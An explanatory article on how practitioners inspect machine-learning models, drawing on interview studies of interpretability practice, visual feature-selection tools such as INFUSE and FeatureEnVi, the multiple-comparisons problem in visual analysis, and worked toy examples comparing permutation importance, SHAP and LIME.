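# How people judge feature importance and read model behaviour during model development

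## What practitioners inspect in a model, and when

Machine-learning models are programs that people fit to examples instead of writing out rule by rule. A model takes an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, and returns an output, such as a risk score or a label. The practitioners who build, test or approve a model, such as data scientists, engineers and researchers, inspect it to learn what it relies on and whether relying on it is sound. They use charts, lists of scores, heatmaps and, for language models, passages of text. Anything of this kind is a *display*, and the claim about the model that a person forms from it is a *reading*.

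Suppose an engineer must decide whether to release a model that labels animals in photographs. She trained it on one part of a photo collection, the *training data*, and it correctly labels nearly all of the photographs she kept out of training, the *held-out data*. A model like this can still have a serious fault. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an image classifier identified horses by a copyright tag that many of the horse photographs carried. Biecek and Samek (2025) cite this case in *Model Science* as an example of a model that is right for the wrong reason.

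The tag is a *spurious signal*, something in the training data that predicts the label but has no meaningful connection with the task. If the engineer's held-out photographs come from the same collection, they carry the tag too, and a model that depends on the tag scores as well as one that depends on the shape of the animal. Biecek and Samek rank evaluations by how difficult the test data are for the model. A random split into training and held-out data ranks low because it assumes that the model will be used on data similar to its training data. Data from a later period, another region or another device rank higher, and inputs chosen to make the model fail rank highest. Harder tests would catch some spurious signals without anyone looking at how the model works. But the engineer has to guess which change of data to try, and she can't tell from a drop in accuracy what caused it.

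### Features, explanations and faithfulness

The word "feature" has two senses in this field. An *input feature* is a variable that the model receives, such as an applicant's age, a word or a pixel. An *internal feature* is a direction or unit in a neural network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) that researchers take to represent a pattern or concept. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes internal features as activation patterns that people can interpret. Most of the practice below concerns input features. *Feature importance* is a number that measures how much a model's output or accuracy depends on an input feature, under some stated definition. An *attribution* divides one prediction into contributions from each input feature.

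A *global explanation* describes the model over a whole dataset, and a *local explanation* describes one prediction. A bank's risk officer might want a global explanation, while a rejected applicant might want a local one.

Some models need no separate explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a *glass-box model* as one whose designers specify its decision logic explicitly and keep it small enough for a person to follow. A decision tree with thousands of branches fails the second condition, even though its logic is explicit. Nobody knows how to build a glass-box equivalent of most large neural networks, so practitioners compute a *post hoc explanation* after training. Because that explanation is a separate calculation about the model, it can be wrong, a problem that glass-box models largely avoid. Its *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects what drives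 the model.

### The development loop

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) gives the fullest account of when practitioners inspect models in the course of their work. It draws on interviews with 22 people at 20 companies in banking, healthcare, transport, social media and other fields. The researchers recruited through acquaintances and referrals and looked for people who had already dealt with interpreting models, so the interviews are good evidence of how people do this work, but not of how common it is. Hong and colleagues distinguish the *builders* of a model from its *breakers* (subject experts, product managers and auditors who look for faults in it) and its *consumers*, who act on its output. One person may fill several roles.

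Model development usually runs through six steps, with returns to earlier ones.

When preparing data, practitioners check whether the records mean what people think they mean. Several interviewees wanted better tools for "data debugging" before training, and one healthcare data scientist said that talks with subject experts sometimes revealed features her team had coded wrongly. Research on explanation has given this step little attention. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) divide what needs explaining into data, analysis set-up, learning process, model output, model quality and the channel of communication, and observe that most surveys of the field concentrate on the output.

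When choosing input features, practitioners ask whether a domain expert would expect a variable to matter and whether the organisation may lawfully use it. A data scientist in finance told Hong and colleagues that he went through data dictionaries with the business staff, variable by variable, before building anything. In heavily regulated industries, some builders and auditors write a "white paper" at this stage that explains each feature and why the set as a whole poses no legal risk.

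**Training.** Practitioners check which settings and data produced the model, and whether its error decreases on data outside the training set as well as inside it.

During diagnosis, practitioners ask why the model gives the outputs it gives. In one approach, builders and breakers agree on inputs for which the right behaviour is clear, then look for unusual inputs on which the model may behave wrongly. Many interviewees had tried LIME and SHAP, two post hoc methods that give each input feature a weight for a single prediction, and many were uneasy with them. One found that LIME's results varied greatly with the random seed. He thought SHAP was more consistent, but would not call that good enough.

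Another approach starts by ranking the input features by importance. One consultant said that the top features were usually banal and that he learned more from the fifth or sixth, where he found things his client had not thought of. This suits someone looking for new insights about the business, but someone looking for spurious signals has as much reason to suspect the top features as the middle ones.

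Teams usually compare versions of a model that differ in features, settings or training data, or compare an old version with its replacement, often on the same input data. Interviewees called these comparisons essential, but Hong and colleagues found no established method or common set of tools for them.

When seeking approval for a model, practitioners check whether the people who will answer for it can accept it. Much of this work is persuasion. A data scientist with nearly ten years in large companies described giving plots to internal audit and legal staff so that they could "carry that up the chain", and the trust he earned gave him more freedom in choosing models. Another interviewee worried that colleagues accept a model because everyone around them already has. Practitioners can also win approval by constraining how a model behaves. The head of machine learning at an internet company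 built constraints into a model so that a higher grade average or law-school test score could never lower an applicant's result, and could then give users a guarantee instead of a chart.

After release, the team often has to return to diagnosis. When a data stream changes or a customer complains, builders have to find the cause, which may lie in the surrounding software rather than the model.

### Practice since 2020

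Later studies agree that explanation tools have spread but disagree about how much they matter. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, concludes that since 2023 practitioners have adopted interpretability toolkits in their daily work and increasingly customise the output of SHAP and LIME to show the features most relevant to their stakeholders. A list of 200 ranked features would not have helped a doctor quoted in the 2020 interviews, who wanted to see the five things doctors always look at. But a display cut down to the expected features can leave out the unexpected one that reveals a fault.

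For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers and product owners who work on article recommendation at nine news organisations. They found that teams rarely prioritised explainability over daily operations, even where a personalised recommender was in production. Some teams had internal visualisation tools that helped engineers talk to the newsroom. These findings suggest less interest in explainability than the review does, and the difference may come largely from who took part. Kareem and colleagues chose people by the system they work on, while many studies of explanation tools recruit people who already use those tools.

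*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 experts from industry and universities, held between December 2023 and September 2024. Eight had used SHAP-based methods and seven had used LIME. Their most common reason for using explanation methods was to justify a model's outputs to clients and other users, followed by debugging. Eleven of the 15 said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. Some also said these methods become impractical on large language models because of the models' size, a limit that matters more now than it did at the time of the interviews.

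The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues covers 34 users of post hoc explanations, of whom 24 worked in universities and only six in industry, so it describes researchers better than product teams. Respondents could give several answers to each question:

| Question | Answers, out of 34 respondents |
|---|---|
| Goal of the explanation | Understanding patterns in data 20; enhancing trust 20; debugging 18; regulatory compliance 3 |
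| Reason for choosing the method | Easy to implement or well documented 18; popular 16; backed by rigorous research 10 |
| How they checked correctness | Against expert knowledge 15; sanity checks 13; a quantitative metric 12; a user study 4; no check 8 |
| How far it helped | Significantly 15; moderately 11 |

Twenty-six of the 34 participants thought explanations had helped at least moderately, but 11 experts in the interviews by Dhaini and colleagues were dissatisfied. These results are compatible because a method can help somewhat and still fall short of what a person needs. Both are also self-reports. Fifteen of the 34 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, so it is unclear how well they could judge whether explanations had helped them.

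### Choosing among automatically generated models

In *Model LineUpper*, Narkar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) watched practitioners use explanations to choose among candidate models. Automated machine-learning (AutoML) systems try many algorithms and settings and give the user a list of candidates, normally ranked by performance alone. Model LineUpper, a visualisation tool, adds explanations to that list. In the test, IBM's AutoML system supplied 16 models, four variants of each of four algorithms. The models predicted whether a loan was high or low grade, using data from 11,553 applications with 47 input features each.

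The tool links three views. The first is a table of accuracy and similar measures. The second shows how important each input feature is in every model. The third is a grid of scatterplots, each comparing two models. Each dot is a loan, plotted by the probabilities that the two models assign to "high grade". Loans that only one of the two models classifies correctly fall into their own regions of the plot. When the user selects a group of dots, the importance view switches from global values to the average SHAP values for those loans. In one example, the selected loans were mostly ones that a tree-based model classified correctly and a logistic regression got wrong. The local values suggested that the regression gave too little weight to the loan's instalment and term.

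Fourteen data scientists from one technology company chose a model, then reconsidered their choice as imaginary colleagues asked for an interpretable model, a model whose reasoning a loan officer would accept, and fewer loans to people likely to default. All 14 looked at global feature importance. To satisfy the loan officer, most narrowed the list to a few models and then favoured those that gave heavy weight to features such as the applicant's credit score. Only a few opened the local explanations, and some said the task was not complex enough to need them. Most said that in their own jobs they often compare models on performance alone because comparison plots take too long to produce.

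The tie-breaking deserves some caution because the tool compared different kinds of importance score. It used the software's built-in scores for tree-based models and the absolute size of the weights for regression models, then rescaled both to a common range. In a random forest, the built-in score adds up how much each feature improves the splits in the trees. Rescaling does not make this equivalent to a regression weight. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, advises against such model-specific scores when explanations have to be compared across models. Some participants also misread features that the AutoML system had transformed, for instance by taking a logarithm. Narkar and colleagues recorded how people chose and how useful they found each view, but did not measure whether people ended up with a better model than they would have using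 the performance table alone.

### Faithfulness, reading and decision

A display improves a model only if it is faithful, the person reads it correctly, and the reading leads to a better decision. Suppose the engineer with the animal classifier obtains a heatmap, which colours each part of a photograph by its contribution to the label, and the colour falls on the copyright tag. If the heatmap is unfaithful, the model may not depend on the tag. If it is faithful, she may still mistake the coloured corner for a patch of grass. Even if she reads it correctly, she may have no way to remove the tag's influence, or no authority to delay the release. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 13 of 34 respondents had trouble fitting explanations into their existing work.

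Misreading often happens when a display passes from one profession to another. Paterakis and colleagues describe engineers who hand over a ranked list of influential variables, believing this explains the model, while the decision-maker wants to know what would happen if a variable were changed. Importance scores do not generally answer that causal question. A physician among the 2020 interviewees had held back explanations for fear that clinicians would read them as causal, but changed his mind when he found they already knew that a symptom is a consequence of a disease and not its cause. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even data scientists over-trusted interpretability tools.

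Researchers have tested faithfulness far more often than the other two. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify the claims of 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences. Of these papers, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed to include a user study. The language model agreed with human readers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers, so these figures are approximate. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that faithfulness is usually necessary but rarely enough. For example, telling a rejected applicant that a lower age would have changed the result may be correct but of no use to him.

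The most common check in the survey was to compare explanations with expert knowledge, which does not separate errors in the model from errors in the explanation. When an explanation agrees with the expert, the model may be sound and the explanation faithful, or the model may depend on an irrelevant cue, such as the copyright tag, that the explanation misses. When the two disagree, the model, the explanation or the expert may be wrong. Five of the 34 respondents had made no check and expected their explanations to be correct because the explanations matched what they had anticipated.

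## Exploring and selecting features by eye

Practitioners look at the data before training because there is no model to explain yet. They look again between training runs, when a score has changed or the model fails on one group of records. In *Visual Predictive Analytics using iFuseML*, Sehgal, Rawat and colleagues say that an analyst has to understand missing values, outliers and correlations between features, among other things, before choosing a model.

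### What plots of the data can reveal

Suppose a bank has a table of past loans. Each row is a loan, each column is an input feature, and the label records whether the borrower repaid.

A histogram of one column shows its *distribution*, or how often each value occurs. A tall spike at a single value, such as an income of exactly 0 or an age of 99, often means that software filled in a default for missing values. A model trained on that column will treat these people as very poor or very old. For a column of categories, a bar chart can reveal one category under several names. *INFUSE* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2014) tests a feature-selection tool on medical records that contain "GLUCOSE - 2 HOUR", "GLUCOSE, 2 HOUR" and "GLUCOSE, TWO-HOUR POSTPRANDIAL" as separate features. These look like one blood test under three names, though a clinician would have to confirm it. Splitting a test this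 way makes each feature rarer, and probably less useful to a model, than one combined feature.

Practitioners also plot the share of missing values in each column and compare it between labels. If the date of the last reminder letter is blank for nearly every repaid loan, the blank itself reveals the label. This is *leakage*, which means that a feature carries information about the label that nobody will have when the model makes its prediction. Recorded values can leak too, and plotting each feature against the label helps catch them. When a single column separates repaid from unpaid loans almost perfectly, the practitioner should check when the bank recorded it.

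People usually display relations between features as a grid of correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two columns follow a straight line. A coefficient near 1 can reveal that two columns record the same thing, such as monthly and annual income. A coefficient near 0 is harder to interpret. If one column takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and another holds their squares, the first determines the second exactly, yet their correlation is 0. A scatterplot shows the curve, and *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one column reduces uncertainty about another, can also detect the relationship.

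Plotting subgroups separately can show that one branch of the bank recorded income before tax and the others after tax. It can also show a relation with the label that reverses between groups and disappears when the groups are pooled. However, small subgroups differ by chance, and the practitioner can't tell from even a large difference whether the records are wrong or the groups really differ. She usually has to ask someone who knows how the data were produced.

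### INFUSE: comparing rankings

Nobody can study thousands of columns by eye. *Feature selection* algorithms score the features and keep those that seem most useful for prediction, but different algorithms keep different features. Krause and colleagues built INFUSE so that analysts could see where the algorithms' selections differ.

The INFUSE team worked with four clinical researchers who wanted to predict which patients would develop diabetes. The data covered 15,038 patients, half with a diabetes diagnosis and half without, matched by age, gender and doctor. The records contained more than 11,000 types of diagnosis, laboratory test, medication and procedure. The team divided the patients at random into ten groups, called folds, and ran four selection algorithms on each fold. INFUSE displayed 859 features, each selected by at least one algorithm, and a feature could receive up to 40 ranks.

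INFUSE draws each feature as a circle with a quarter for each algorithm and ten slices in each quarter, one per fold. A bar grows inward from the rim of each slice, and a longer bar means a better rank. An empty slice means the algorithm did not select the feature in that fold. Krause and colleagues had tried bars growing outward from the centre, but these made a poor rank hard to tell from no rank. Analysts can arrange the circles in a grid, or in a scatterplot of average rank against the number of times the algorithms picked each feature. A separate table shows the accuracy of four types of model trained on each algorithm's selection, measured by *AUC*, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of patients by risk and 0.5 for guessing. The analyst picks features by clicking on them or drawing a loop around them, and INFUSE trains and scores models on that set.

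The clinical researchers noticed at once that many circles were half full, meaning that two algorithms ranked those features highly and the other two ignored them. A bug caused part of the disagreement, because one algorithm divided by zero whenever a feature occurred in no patient without diabetes. Much of the disagreement remained after the team fixed it, because two of the algorithms use only whether a record contains a test or drug, while the other two also use its value. If doctors order a glucose test equally often for patients with and without diabetes, the result may be a strong predictor of diabetes even though the presence of the test is not. The team had judged the resulting models similarly accurate, so the accuracy table alone would probably not have led them to the bug.

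Krause and colleagues concluded that the feature ranking made clinical sense because the medications that every algorithm picked in every fold were drugs that lower blood sugar, a common treatment for diabetes. But leakage would also lead the algorithms to pick these drugs. The aim was to predict diabetes in advance, and a patient who already takes a diabetes drug has probably been diagnosed. The displayed features also include "Diabetes with Renal Manifestation". Krause and colleagues do not say whether they cut off each record before the diagnosis. The best automatic selection reached an AUC of only 0.638, so a leak affecting most patients is unlikely, but one could have affected a few. Comparing a ranking with expert knowledge is a weak check for leakage, since experts often expect the leaking feature to matter.

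In the published example, a hand-picked set of features raised the best AUC from 0.638 to 0.649. INFUSE scored that set on the same folds that had produced the displayed rankings, so some of this small gain may come from choices that suit those particular patients. The rest of the evaluation describes what the four researchers found and said. They expected that merging features from several algorithms would improve their models, but the study did not follow them far enough to show whether it did.

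### FeatureEnVi: changing the features

*FeatureEnVi* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2021) extended this kind of tool from choosing features to altering and combining them. It takes a table of numbers with a class label and trains XGBoost, which builds many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

FeatureEnVi's first display sorts the records by the probability that the model gives to their true class and divides them into four slices, from "Worst" to "Best". The user can move the outer boundaries. A coloured table shows each feature's scores from five selection techniques and their average. Two more diagrams show each feature's correlation and mutual information with the label, for all records and within each slice, and lines connect features that correlate strongly with each other. The user decides which features to drop, transform (by taking a logarithm,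 for example) or combine by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. FeatureEnVi keeps a history of these steps and compares the current accuracy, precision and recall with the best so far. *Precision* is the share of records assigned to a class that belong to it, and *recall* is the share of records in a class that the model assigns to it.

Chatzimparmpas and colleagues started with 11 chemical features of 1,599 red wines and dropped the five with the lowest scores. They dropped a sixth because it correlated only 10% with quality and overlapped with other features. They then multiplied two transformed features to make a new one that ranked above both. The resulting six features had a better combined score than the original 11 in cross-validation on the same wines they had been exploring.

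In a second case, the team worked with an outside machine-learning expert to predict which molecules are biodegradable. One feature looked useless in the slice of worst-classified molecules, but the team kept it after finding that it was informative in the neighbouring slice. They reduced 41 features to 24, transformed nine of these and built two new ones, for a total of 26. They then scored the model on a test set of 218 molecules and an external set of 670, which was a stronger test than in the first case.

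Accuracy was 89% on both the test set and the external set, against 87% and 83% in an earlier study by Mansouri and colleagues. Recall was also higher, but precision was four points lower on both sets. The feature work doesn't account for all of the improvement in accuracy, because the earlier study used different algorithms. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues attribute two points of accuracy on the test set, or about four molecules, to the feature work, and list no such gain on the external set. The six-point lead on the external set therefore seems to come mostly from XGBoost.

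Three experts tried the system in interviews of about an hour each and praised it, although one at first found the number of statistics overwhelming. The interviews did not measure whether the experts could produce better features with the system than without it. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues also acknowledge that 41 features are already difficult to explore in several slices at once.

### Suggestions from people, algorithms and language models

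Practitioners can also start from features that other people or algorithms propose. In *Towards Feature Engineering with Human and AI's Knowledge* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 14 practitioners chose features for predicting how many Olympic medals each country would win. They worked in a computational notebook, a document that mixes code with its results. A table in the notebook listed 99 features, with the definition, description and creator of each. Ten came from people's published solutions to the same task, and 89 came from deep feature synthesis, an algorithm that chains simple operations across linked tables, for instance by adding up a country's medals at each Games and averaging the totals.

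Participants tried about eight combinations of features on average, checking the model's score after each. Their final scores ranged from 0.780 to 0.871. Thirteen of the 14 participants chose a mixture of human and AI features, and one chose only AI features. Four based their choice on whether a human or an AI had created a feature, seven used that information to decide what to test, and three ignored it. Participants trusted the human features more and found them easier to explain, and some discarded AI features that performed well because they could not understand them. One said he had to justify his features to product managers.

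These ratings do not show that practitioners distrust features because they come from an AI. Zhu and colleagues took human features only from highly rated notebooks, and only where the creator had explained them in detail, whereas the AI features came with automatic descriptions that participants found generic. A well-described AI feature might have been rated higher. The study also had no group working without suggestions, so it cannot show whether the suggestions improved the models.

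Language models now do some of the work of inventing features. According to *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Learning* (Li, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), the language model in CAAFE, a system from 2023, receives descriptions of the task and the columns and proposes meaningful new features over several rounds. It also selects which proposals to try, as do the language models in several later systems, including some from 2025. Li and colleagues object that language models estimate the value of a proposal poorly and waste trials on unpromising ones.

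In their own system, the language model only generates proposals. A second, smaller model learns from the results of earlier trials to estimate how much each proposal would improve the score, with a margin of uncertainty. The system ranks proposals by the estimate plus the margin, so that uncertain proposals also get a chance. It may then prompt a person to compare the top proposal with one alternative, but only if the possible gain justifies the effort.

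Suppose, for example, that the favourite should improve the score by between 0.010 and 0.030. If an alternative might add between 0.014 and 0.022, switching to it could gain at most 0.022 − 0.010 = 0.012, so a question may be worthwhile. If the alternative could add at most 0.007, there is no reason to ask, because the favourite should add at least 0.010.

Li and colleagues report that the method gave better predictions than automatic baselines across a range of datasets and reduced participants' mental effort in a user study. The person's task is much smaller than in INFUSE or FeatureEnVi, because she compares two proposed operations and need not look at the distribution of the data. She therefore has less opportunity to notice a filled-in default value or a leaking column, so someone still has to inspect the table.

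### False patterns from repeated looks

All these methods involve many comparisons on the same data, so some irrelevant features will look useful by chance. Suppose a practitioner tests 100 features at the 5% significance level, and none of them is related to the label. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so about five will pass (100 × 0.05). If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4%.

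If the data also contains ten features that do predict the label, and the test detects each with a probability of 80%, the practitioner can expect 13 hits, eight real and five false, with nothing on the screen to distinguish them. If she tests the 13 again on held-out records that nobody has examined, she can expect about 0.25 false hits to pass, and about 6.4 real ones if the new test is equally sensitive.

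A *Bonferroni correction* uses the original data but makes each test stricter by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 110 features, each must pass at about the 0.045% level. The correction is hard to apply to visual exploration because people rarely count the charts they glance at and dismiss, and they choose the next chart in response to the last one. As *VizRec* (2018) explains, standard corrections assume a set of tests fixed independently of the data. A correction can still work if the analyst decides in advance which charts are possible and counts all of them, but the simplest and safest method is to test each finding on an independent sample. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) proposes software that counts the tests by treating every chart as a hypothesis unless the user says otherwise.

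Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often the insights people report from visual analysis are false. They asked 28 analysts to report reliable observations from an interactive tool, using data generated from known patterns so that they could check every claim. Over 60% of the reported insights were false. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) describes the analysts as moderately experienced. The percentage depends on how many real patterns the data contained, so it does not give the error rate for other datasets. The researchers also found that a correction counting every chart the analysts had looked at, including those that led to no insight, performed about as well as checking against separate data.

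Better displays can also help. In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) gave participants a task with many comparisons and paid them according to their decisions. Charts that showed uncertainty could improve these decisions, and participants made fewer false discoveries than they would have without any correction for the number of comparisons.

Looking through many charts undermines claims about future data more than it affects the search for errors. Two identical columns are identical however many charts the practitioner opened before noticing. But a feature that seems to predict default needs to be tested on held-out data that nobody has used to make choices. A practitioner who checks eight combinations against one test set and keeps the best has begun to fit her choice to that set, and people who repeatedly correct a model through feedback can overfit in a similar way. The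 usual remedy is to compare candidates on a *validation set* and keep a separate test set for a single final check.

### How well researchers have tested these tools

*Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) examined 52 papers on visual tools for machine learning, including INFUSE and FeatureEnVi. All 52 used a case study to show that their tool worked, typically a story in which an expert or an imagined user looks at the displays and discovers something. Twenty-seven described a change that someone made to a model or its data as a result, and in 15 of them that person was an expert. Only 19 described or measured the effect, so more than 60% of the 52 gave no concrete evidence that the tool had affected the model or the process of building it. Only eight measured how well users performed.

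The studies also drew on a narrow range of people and data. Many papers relied on a few experts, and several consulted the same experts during both design and evaluation. In three papers, the authors served as the experts. Well-known public datasets were common, which makes success easier to arrange because researchers already know what there is to find. Few papers reported how many examples their authors had tried before choosing which to publish. Subramonyam and Hullman compare a successful case study to an existence proof, because it shows that a tool can help once. To show that it helps on average, researchers would need many more cases and a comparison with what the same experts would do without the tool.

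The review covers 52 of 76 eligible papers published up to 2022, and after a shared trial on five papers, only one person read each paper. Despite these limits, its criticism applies to both tools described here. INFUSE exposed a real bug, and the FeatureEnVi team tested its final features on separate molecules, but neither study compared people with and without the tool.

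## Scores of feature importance

Exploring the data can suggest which input features ought to matter. Once a practitioner has trained a model, she can measure which features it depends on. Most tools show the result as a bar chart with one bar per feature. The charts look much the same whichever method produced them, but the methods measure different things. The differences are easiest to see in a model small enough to work out by hand.

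Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on two input features. E is 1 if the applicant is employed and 0 if not, and H is 1 if she owns her home and 0 if not. The score is

f = 10E + 6H + 4EH

so employment adds 10 points, a home adds 6, and having both adds another 4. Half of all applicants are employed, half own a home, and the two are independent. The four kinds of applicant are then equally common, with scores of 20, 10, 6 and 0 and a mean of 9.

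### Permutation importance

*Permutation importance* measures how much worse a model predicts when one feature stops carrying information. The practitioner computes the model's error on a set of records, randomly shuffles one column's values among the records, and computes the error again without retraining. The increase in error is the feature's importance. Shuffling keeps the same values in the column but breaks their connection with the label and the other columns. Leo Breiman introduced the method for random forests in 2001, but it works with any model.

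If the true labels in the example equal f, and the error is the squared difference between score and label, the error starts at zero. Shuffling E changes its value for half of the applicants on average. When it changes for someone who doesn't own a home, the score moves by 10 points, a squared error of 100. For a homeowner, the score moves by 14 points, a squared error of 196. These average 148, and since E changes for only half of the applicants, its importance is 74. The same steps for H give squared errors of 36 and 100, an average of 68 and an importance of 34.

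*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines a version called *model reliance*, which divides the error after shuffling by the error before. A value of 2 means that the error doubles, and a value of 1 means that the model's accuracy does not depend on the feature. The bank's model makes no errors before shuffling, so the ratio is undefined and only the difference between the two errors can be used. Fisher and colleagues also average over every possible pairing of records, whereas Breiman used one random shuffle, so their result does not depend on which shuffle is drawn.

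Permutation importance depends on the labels, so it can miss a feature that the model uses without benefit. Suppose the model had also learned to add 3 points when the application number is odd, which has nothing to do with repayment. This makes predictions on new records worse, but shuffling the application numbers leaves them equally bad, so the importance is zero. The column would look useful on the training data, because the model learned the accidental pattern there. Breiman's method avoids this by measuring importance on held-out records. Fisher and colleagues show that practitioners can sometimes use the training data safely, depending on the sample size and the complexity of the models.

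### Shapley values and SHAP

To explain one applicant's score, many practitioners use *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members. The features are the members, and the winnings are the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S ⊆ F∖{i}</sub> [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

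Here F is the set of all features, S is any subset that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. So φ<sub>i</sub> is the average change in the expected output when feature i becomes known, over all orderings of the features.

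The difficulty is in v(S), because most models cannot run with a column missing. The usual solution is to treat a feature as absent by letting it vary, and to average the model's output over its possible values. For an employed homeowner, with E = H = 1, the steps are:

- With nothing known, the expected score is the mean, 9.
- With only E known, it is 10 + 3 + 2 = 15.
- With only H known, it is 5 + 6 + 2 = 13.
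- With both known, it is 20.

Employment adds 6 points if it becomes known first (15 − 9) and 7 if it becomes known second (20 − 13), so its Shapley value is the average, 6.5. Home ownership adds 4 or 5, so its value is 4.5. The two values add up to 11, which is the applicant's 20 minus the mean of 9.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied Shapley values to machine learning under the name SHAP. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores and the starting value add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features. The proof holds only for a given value function v and does not determine how to define an absent feature. It therefore does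 not single out SHAP as the correct attribution, although it is often read that way.

Thirty features have over a billion subsets, so SHAP has to approximate the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a linear regression to the results. They derived regression weights that make the solution equal to the Shapley values. In the bank example, the regression has to give 9 with neither feature and 20 with both. Employment alone adds 6 and a home alone adds 4, so the regression splits the remaining point equally and gives them scores of 6.5 and 4.5. If the model is a weighted sum of independent features, no sampling is needed, because each feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean.

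SHAP software ranks features globally by averaging the absolute values of their scores over many records. The score for E is 6.5 or 5.5 for employed applicants and −6.5 or −5.5 for the others, depending on home ownership, so averaging the signed scores would give zero. The mean absolute values are 6 for E and 4 for H.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different approach with LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME fits a simple model to the complex one in the neighbourhood of a single case. It first describes the case as a list of parts that are present or absent, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then removes random sets of parts, runs the original model on each altered version, and looks for the linear model g that minimises

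Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered version, z′ is its list of present and absent parts, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks with the distance D from the original case. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), and the width σ determines how far the neighbourhood extends. LIME also limits g to a fixed number of parts so that a person can read the result.

For the employed homeowner, suppose that removing a feature sets it to 0 and that LIME tries all four combinations once. If the neighbourhood is so wide that all four count equally, the weights in g are 12 for E and 8 for H. If a combination counts a quarter as much for each feature removed, the weights are 13.2 and 9.2. As the neighbourhood narrows further, they approach 14 and 10, the points that this applicant would lose by losing only her job or only her home. The model is the same in each case and none of the settings is wrong, so someone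 comparing two LIME charts needs to know that the settings match.

When an input has hundreds of words or image patches, LIME can try only a sample of their combinations. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the method as fairly robust to this sampling, but a practitioner interviewed by Hong and colleagues saw large differences between random seeds. The choice of parts also limits what LIME can find. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no list of present and absent patches will show this. If the model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, no linear fit will be faithful, although LIME can report how well the fit matches the model on the samples it tried.

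LIME can still reveal problems in a model with high accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of the prediction for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism class.

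The scores for the bank's model are:

| Score | What it measures | E | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Increase in squared error over all applicants when the column no longer matches the rest of the record | 74 | 34 |
| Shapley value | Share of the gap between one applicant's score and the mean (for E = H = 1) | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | How far the feature typically moves a score from the mean | 6 | 4 |
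| LIME weight | Slope of a linear fit around one applicant (for E = H = 1) | 12 to 14 | 8 to 10 |

Employment ranks first in all four. The figures in the first row are in squared points, so they don't show that employment matters more than twice as much as home ownership. Their square roots, 8.6 and 5.8, have nearly the same ratio as 6 and 4.

### When features share information

The ranking itself can go wrong when two columns carry the same information. Suppose the bank records employment twice, in E and in a copy E2 from a second form, and the model is

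f = 5E + 5E2 + 6H

Employment is still worth 10 points and owning a home is worth 6. But shuffling E alone moves the score by only 5 points for half of the applicants, which gives E an importance score of 25/2 = 12.5. Shuffling H gives 36/2 = 18. In the bar chart, home ownership comes first and the two employment columns come last. If the practitioner shuffles both employment columns together, so that they stay equal, their joint importance score is 100/2 = 50.

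Mean absolute Shapley values also rank each copy (2.5) below H (3). In this example, adding the two copies' values gives 5, which restores the right order. Adding their permutation scores gives only 25, half of their true joint importance, so the practitioner has to shuffle the copies together. If she cuts both columns because they look weak, she removes the most valuable information in the data. If she cuts only one and retrains, the permutation score of the other rises from 12.5 to 50.

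Some practitioners measure importance by retraining without a feature and comparing accuracy. In this example, the score is zero for either copy, because the retrained model can use the other. Fisher and colleagues point out that this procedure compares two models, so it does not measure how much either one relies on the feature. It is useful for deciding whether to keep collecting a column, but not for finding out what the current model uses.

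Redundancy also lets several models predict equally well while relying on different columns. The models 10E + 6H, 10E2 + 6H and 5E + 5E2 + 6H give every real applicant the same score, but the permutation importance of E is 50 in the first, 0 in the second and 12.5 in the third. Statisticians call this the *Rashomon effect*. Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as a reference model. If even the highest value is low, the practitioner can discard the feature with little loss of accuracy.

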